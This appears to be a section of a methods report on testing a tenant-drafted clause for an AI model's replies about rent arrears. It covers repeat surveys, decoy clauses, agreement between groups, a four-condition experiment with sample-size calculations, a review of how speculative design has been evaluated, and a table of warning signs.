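Suppose a session with 24 tenants has produced the clause "Tell tenants in arrears where they stand, but leave agreeing payments to a housing officer." The housing association can test both the clause and the session before adopting anything. The tests range from one that takes a single email to one that needs about 3,400 people.

### Repeating the questions

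The association can send tenants the same questions a few weeks later to see whether their revisions lasted. Some answers will change anyway, so it needs to know how many to expect. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two invented patients should get the only available kidney, and repeated six of the choices in up to ten sessions over two weeks. People hardly ever changed their answers when nearly everyone favoured the same patient, but they departed from their own usual answer 10–18% of the time when opinion was divided. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a similar study with 404 people over three to five sessions and found 6–20%, with more changes on choices that involved more trade-offs.

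Nobody had shown these people an artefact or given them a new argument. Someone who gives their usual answer 90% of the time will give different answers on two occasions 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). At that rate, about four of the 24 tenants would switch sides between two surveys even if the session had no effect. The tenants' rate could be lower, because people in Boerstler and colleagues' second study typically chose a patient within five to seven seconds. It could also be higher, because Keswani and colleagues analysed only people who came back at least twice, who were probably more careful than those who dropped out.

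The association can measure the rate by adding a few control questions about clauses that the session did not cover. If ten tenants switched sides on arrears and about four did on each control question, the session probably had an effect. The follow-up then shows how many of the ten still hold their new view. In both kidney studies, the researchers shuffled the patients' features and positions to make repeated choices harder to recognise. The association can similarly change the tenant's name and the order of the cases.

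### Asking participants, then predicting their judgements

The association can use the same email to ask participants whether the final clause matches what they meant and what it leaves out. OpenAI skipped this step in its survey of 1,000 people. Participants may say yes out of politeness, so the association could also show them a decoy, a clause on the same subject written by someone who has not read the session records. If 20 tenants accept the real clause and 19 accept the decoy, their approval is weak evidence that the drafters understood them.

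A vague clause can also win approval because people interpret it differently. To check for this, the association gives the clause and ten held-out cases to someone who did not attend the session. This person uses only the clause to predict whether each tenant will find each reply acceptable. The tenants then judge the replies.

The score needs a lower and an upper reference point. The lower one is the score from always predicting "acceptable", which is 65% if tenants accept 65% of the replies. The upper one depends on how consistent tenants are. If they give their usual answer only 90% of the time, even a perfect account of their views will be right about 90% of the time. A clause that predicts 75% of the judgements correctly has gained 10 of the 25 percentage points between the two reference points.

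A clause can score low because participants' own judgements are unstable. Keswani and colleagues found that simple models made 5–16% more errors when predicting people whose answers and apparent reasoning were unstable. To see whether the session helped, the association should have the same person also make predictions from the clause it drafted before the session. If predictions from the old clause are as accurate as those from the new one, the session may have made participants feel heard without giving the drafters any new information.

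### A second group and a second artefact

A second group, with a different facilitator and no contact with the first, can write its own clause from the same artefact. Researchers can then apply both clauses to the same held-out cases and count how often the verdicts match. This is more informative than comparing the clauses' wording, because different words can require the same behaviour.

Some agreement will be due to chance. Suppose each clause allows 80% of the replies in 20 cases, and the two agree on 18 cases (90%). Two unrelated clauses that each allowed 80% would agree on about 68% of cases (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). On a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect agreement), their score is:

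(0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.69

The groups have a lot in common, but the two cases on which they disagree deserve more attention than the score.

Two groups may also agree because they saw the same artefact. Showing people different artefacts tests this. For the clause "Tell tenants bluntly when a plan is bad," artefact A could be the scene about the bad loan, which favours bluntness, and artefact B the scene about the hardship fund, which counts against it. The association randomly assigns each tenant to see A or B. If 70% endorse the clause after A and 45% after B, 25 percentage points of support depend on which artefact tenants saw.

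With only 20 tenants per artefact, this result would mean that 14 endorsed the clause after seeing A and nine after seeing B, and the true difference could plausibly be from −5 to 55 percentage points. With 100 per artefact, the range narrows to about 12 to 38. A third group that sees neither artefact would show how each one changed support. If 50% of that group endorse the clause, A raised support by 20 points and B lowered it by five.

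Each group then sees the other artefact and scores the clause again. If support ends up at about 57% in both groups, each artefact had probably left out something that mattered. If the groups remain far apart, the order in which people saw the artefacts is still affecting their answers. Even identical support would not prove the artefacts were neutral, because both could push people in the same direction.

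The artefact's form may matter as well as its story. In the 32 case studies Mauri and colleagues reviewed, projects that used invented objects mostly identified risks, while those that used scenarios more often identified wider implications and values. Nobody assigned the forms at random, so researchers who were already looking for risks may have preferred objects. Still, it would be worth comparing an object with a written scenario on the same clause.

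### An experiment with four conditions

None of these tests can show that an artefact works better than a cheaper method. That requires an experiment that randomly assigns participants to methods, so that the groups do not differ systematically in other ways. A fair experiment has four conditions.

| Condition | What participants see | Written prediction first? |
|---|---|---|
| Survey questions alone | The clause, with general questions about it | No |
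| Written cases | A tenant's request and the assistant's reply, as text | No |
| Artefact | An acted scene with the same request and reply | No |
| Artefact after a prediction | The same acted scene | Yes |

Comparing the written cases with the survey questions isolates the effect of concreteness. Comparing the two artefact conditions isolates the effect of predicting, because the scene is identical. Comparing the written cases with the artefact without a prediction shows what acting out the scene adds to the same words, which matters most to an organiser deciding whether to pay for actors. If predicting helps, the organiser should next try adding a prediction to the written cases, since people may not need the artefact to get that benefit.

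Written cases are a demanding comparison for the artefact. *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026) uses short written cases, or vignettes, because they give more context than ordinary survey questions and let researchers vary one detail at a time. Its cases vary who is judging, what the text is for and four features of how the writer used AI, giving 96 possible combinations. The experiment on arrears should likewise use several requests and replies, so that the result does not depend on one memorable tenant.

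Time, payment and facilitation must be equal across the conditions. If the artefact sessions last 90 minutes and the survey takes ten, any improvement might come from the extra time to think. The survey group should spend the remaining time writing reasons and describing situations from their own lives. People who get the artefact but make no prediction need a task that takes as long as predicting, such as describing the tenant's flat. Unequal pay could affect who stays and how hard they try. The same facilitators should run every condition from a script, since a good facilitator could otherwise make a poor method look effective.

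Each participant finishes by writing the rule they would want and judging one new reply from a live model. Someone who does not know which condition the participant was in uses the rule to predict that judgement. The outcome is whether the prediction was right.

Discussion should be a separate factor, so that nobody mistakes its effect for the artefact's. In each condition, half the participants talk in groups of five and write one rule together, while the other half spend the same time working alone.

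### How many people the experiment needs

Suppose rules from one condition predict 60% of judgements and the organiser wants to be able to detect a rise to 70% in another. The number of people needed in each condition is about:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3) / (0.7 − 0.6)² ≈ 353

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided significance level of 5%, so if the two conditions were equal, the experiment would wrongly report a difference, in either direction, 5% of the time. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, which is the chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The terms 0.6 × 0.4 and 0.7 × 0.3 measure how much individual results vary. The denominator is the square of the difference, so smaller improvements take many more people to detect. A rise from 60% to 65% would need about 1,470 people per condition.

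This calculation assumes one outcome per person and that no participant's result is related to another's. People who discuss a case together break the second assumption, because they share a conversation, a facilitator and a rule. The intraclass correlation measures how much alike the results within a group are. At 0, members of a group are no more alike than strangers, and at 1, everyone in a group has the same result. With groups of five and a correlation of 0.1, the required number rises by a factor of:

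1 + (5 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.4

That makes about 495 people, or 99 groups, in each condition. Four conditions with discussion would need 1,980 people, and running every comparison both with and without discussion would need about 3,400. The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption, so a pilot should estimate it first.

Asking each person to judge more cases reduces the number. If participants work alone and judge ten cases each, and the results for one person have a correlation of 0.2, about 99 people per condition would be enough:

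353 × (1 + 9 × 0.2) / 10 ≈ 99

The ten cases still have to be varied, or the result will apply only to situations like them.

A workshop of 24 people cannot show that one method is generally better than another. Even with 24 people in each condition, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement only if the share of correct predictions rose from 60% to more than 90%. But a single tenant can show that a concern exists, and a single bad reply can reveal a gap in a clause. Organisers can also record which reasons people gave, which wording they misunderstood and what made someone change position. If organisers of small workshops follow the same script and publish their raw counts, their results can be combined. Forty organisers who each ran ten groups could together complete the experiment with discussion.

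### What evaluations have measured

No published evaluation of speculative design discussed here comes close to this experiment, partly because many designers never claimed to measure anything. In *Evaluating Design Fiction*, Baumer, Blythe and Tanenbaum (2020) note that there is no agreement on what makes design fiction good. They wrote fictional reviews in which reviewers from different traditions reach opposite verdicts on an imaginary conference paper, and they argue that evaluation should fit the kind of knowledge designers claim to produce. By that standard, researchers who claim to know what tenants value need a test of prediction, while Dunne and Raby don't need one for their compass table because they wanted only a debate.

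*Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 59 papers that used scenarios or speculative design to explore new technologies. The most common aim, in 22 papers, was to gather people's needs and values. The most common level of participation was consultation, in which people rank or comment on options, usually written by experts. Participants had authority over the outcome in only five papers. The review recorded who wrote the scenarios and who judged them, but not whether the judgements held up later.

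Evaluation has mostly consisted of asking an audience to talk. *A systematic literature review of the speculative design process* (Cardenas Cordova, Kelly and Rezayan, 2025) found that 21 of 52 publications used group discussions to draw out responses, six used interviews or focus groups, and four used surveys or questionnaires. These methods can produce useful reasons, but a lively discussion is not evidence that anyone's view will last. Mauri and colleagues add that most of the papers they reviewed did not document their process or outcomes thoroughly, which makes the projects hard to repeat.

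Participatory design has a similar gap. In *Evaluation in participatory design*, Bossen, Dindler and Iversen surveyed conference papers from 1990 to 2014 and special journal issues. They judged 66 papers relevant, but only 17 evaluated the field's central aims of mutual learning, empowerment, democracy and better workplaces. These evaluations generally gave little detail about their methods, and researchers, not participants, led them. The workshop proposal *Evaluation, sustainability and long-term effects of participatory design projects* notes that projects rarely examine what participants gained or the long-term effects.

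A few researchers have followed up with participants. Chung and Liang, for example, later interviewed players of a storytelling game called Once Upon a Future, but asked about the experiences the game's sounds had evoked, not whether the players' values had changed. None of the three reviews of speculative work lists predicting people's judgements of new cases as a method. OpenAI did make such predictions from its survey, with modest success, but the survey used ranked replies rather than a speculative artefact. The case for using artefacts as a source of values data therefore rests on plausible explanations and small studies.

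### Warning signs

| Warning sign | Decision |
|---|---|
| As many people switch sides on the control questions as on the clause | **Narrow the claim.** Report the concerns people raised, but not a change of opinion. |
| Most revisions disappear within a month, and people no longer accept the reasons they gave | **Discard** the scores from the end of the session. |
| Participants accept a decoy clause as readily as the real one | **Repeat** the check, showing a model's replies under each clause. |
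| The clause predicts no better than always guessing the most common verdict | **Discard** the clause as a summary of the group's values, and return to the reasons. |
| The clause predicts its authors' judgements but not those of other people it affects | **Narrow the claim** to the people who took part. |
| Two groups' clauses give opposite verdicts on important cases | **Repeat** with a third group, and adopt neither clause in the meantime. |
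| Support changes greatly when the artefacts change | **Narrow the claim.** Report each percentage beside the artefact that preceded it. |
| Nobody wrote down an expectation before seeing the artefact | **Discard** any measure of the expectation gap, but keep the objections. |
| One condition had more time, higher pay or a better facilitator | **Repeat** the comparison on equal terms. |
| Many more people drop out of one condition than the others | **Repeat** with better support for attendance, because the remaining groups may no longer be alike. |
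| The facilitator told participants which answer the organiser wanted | **Discard** every score given after that point. |
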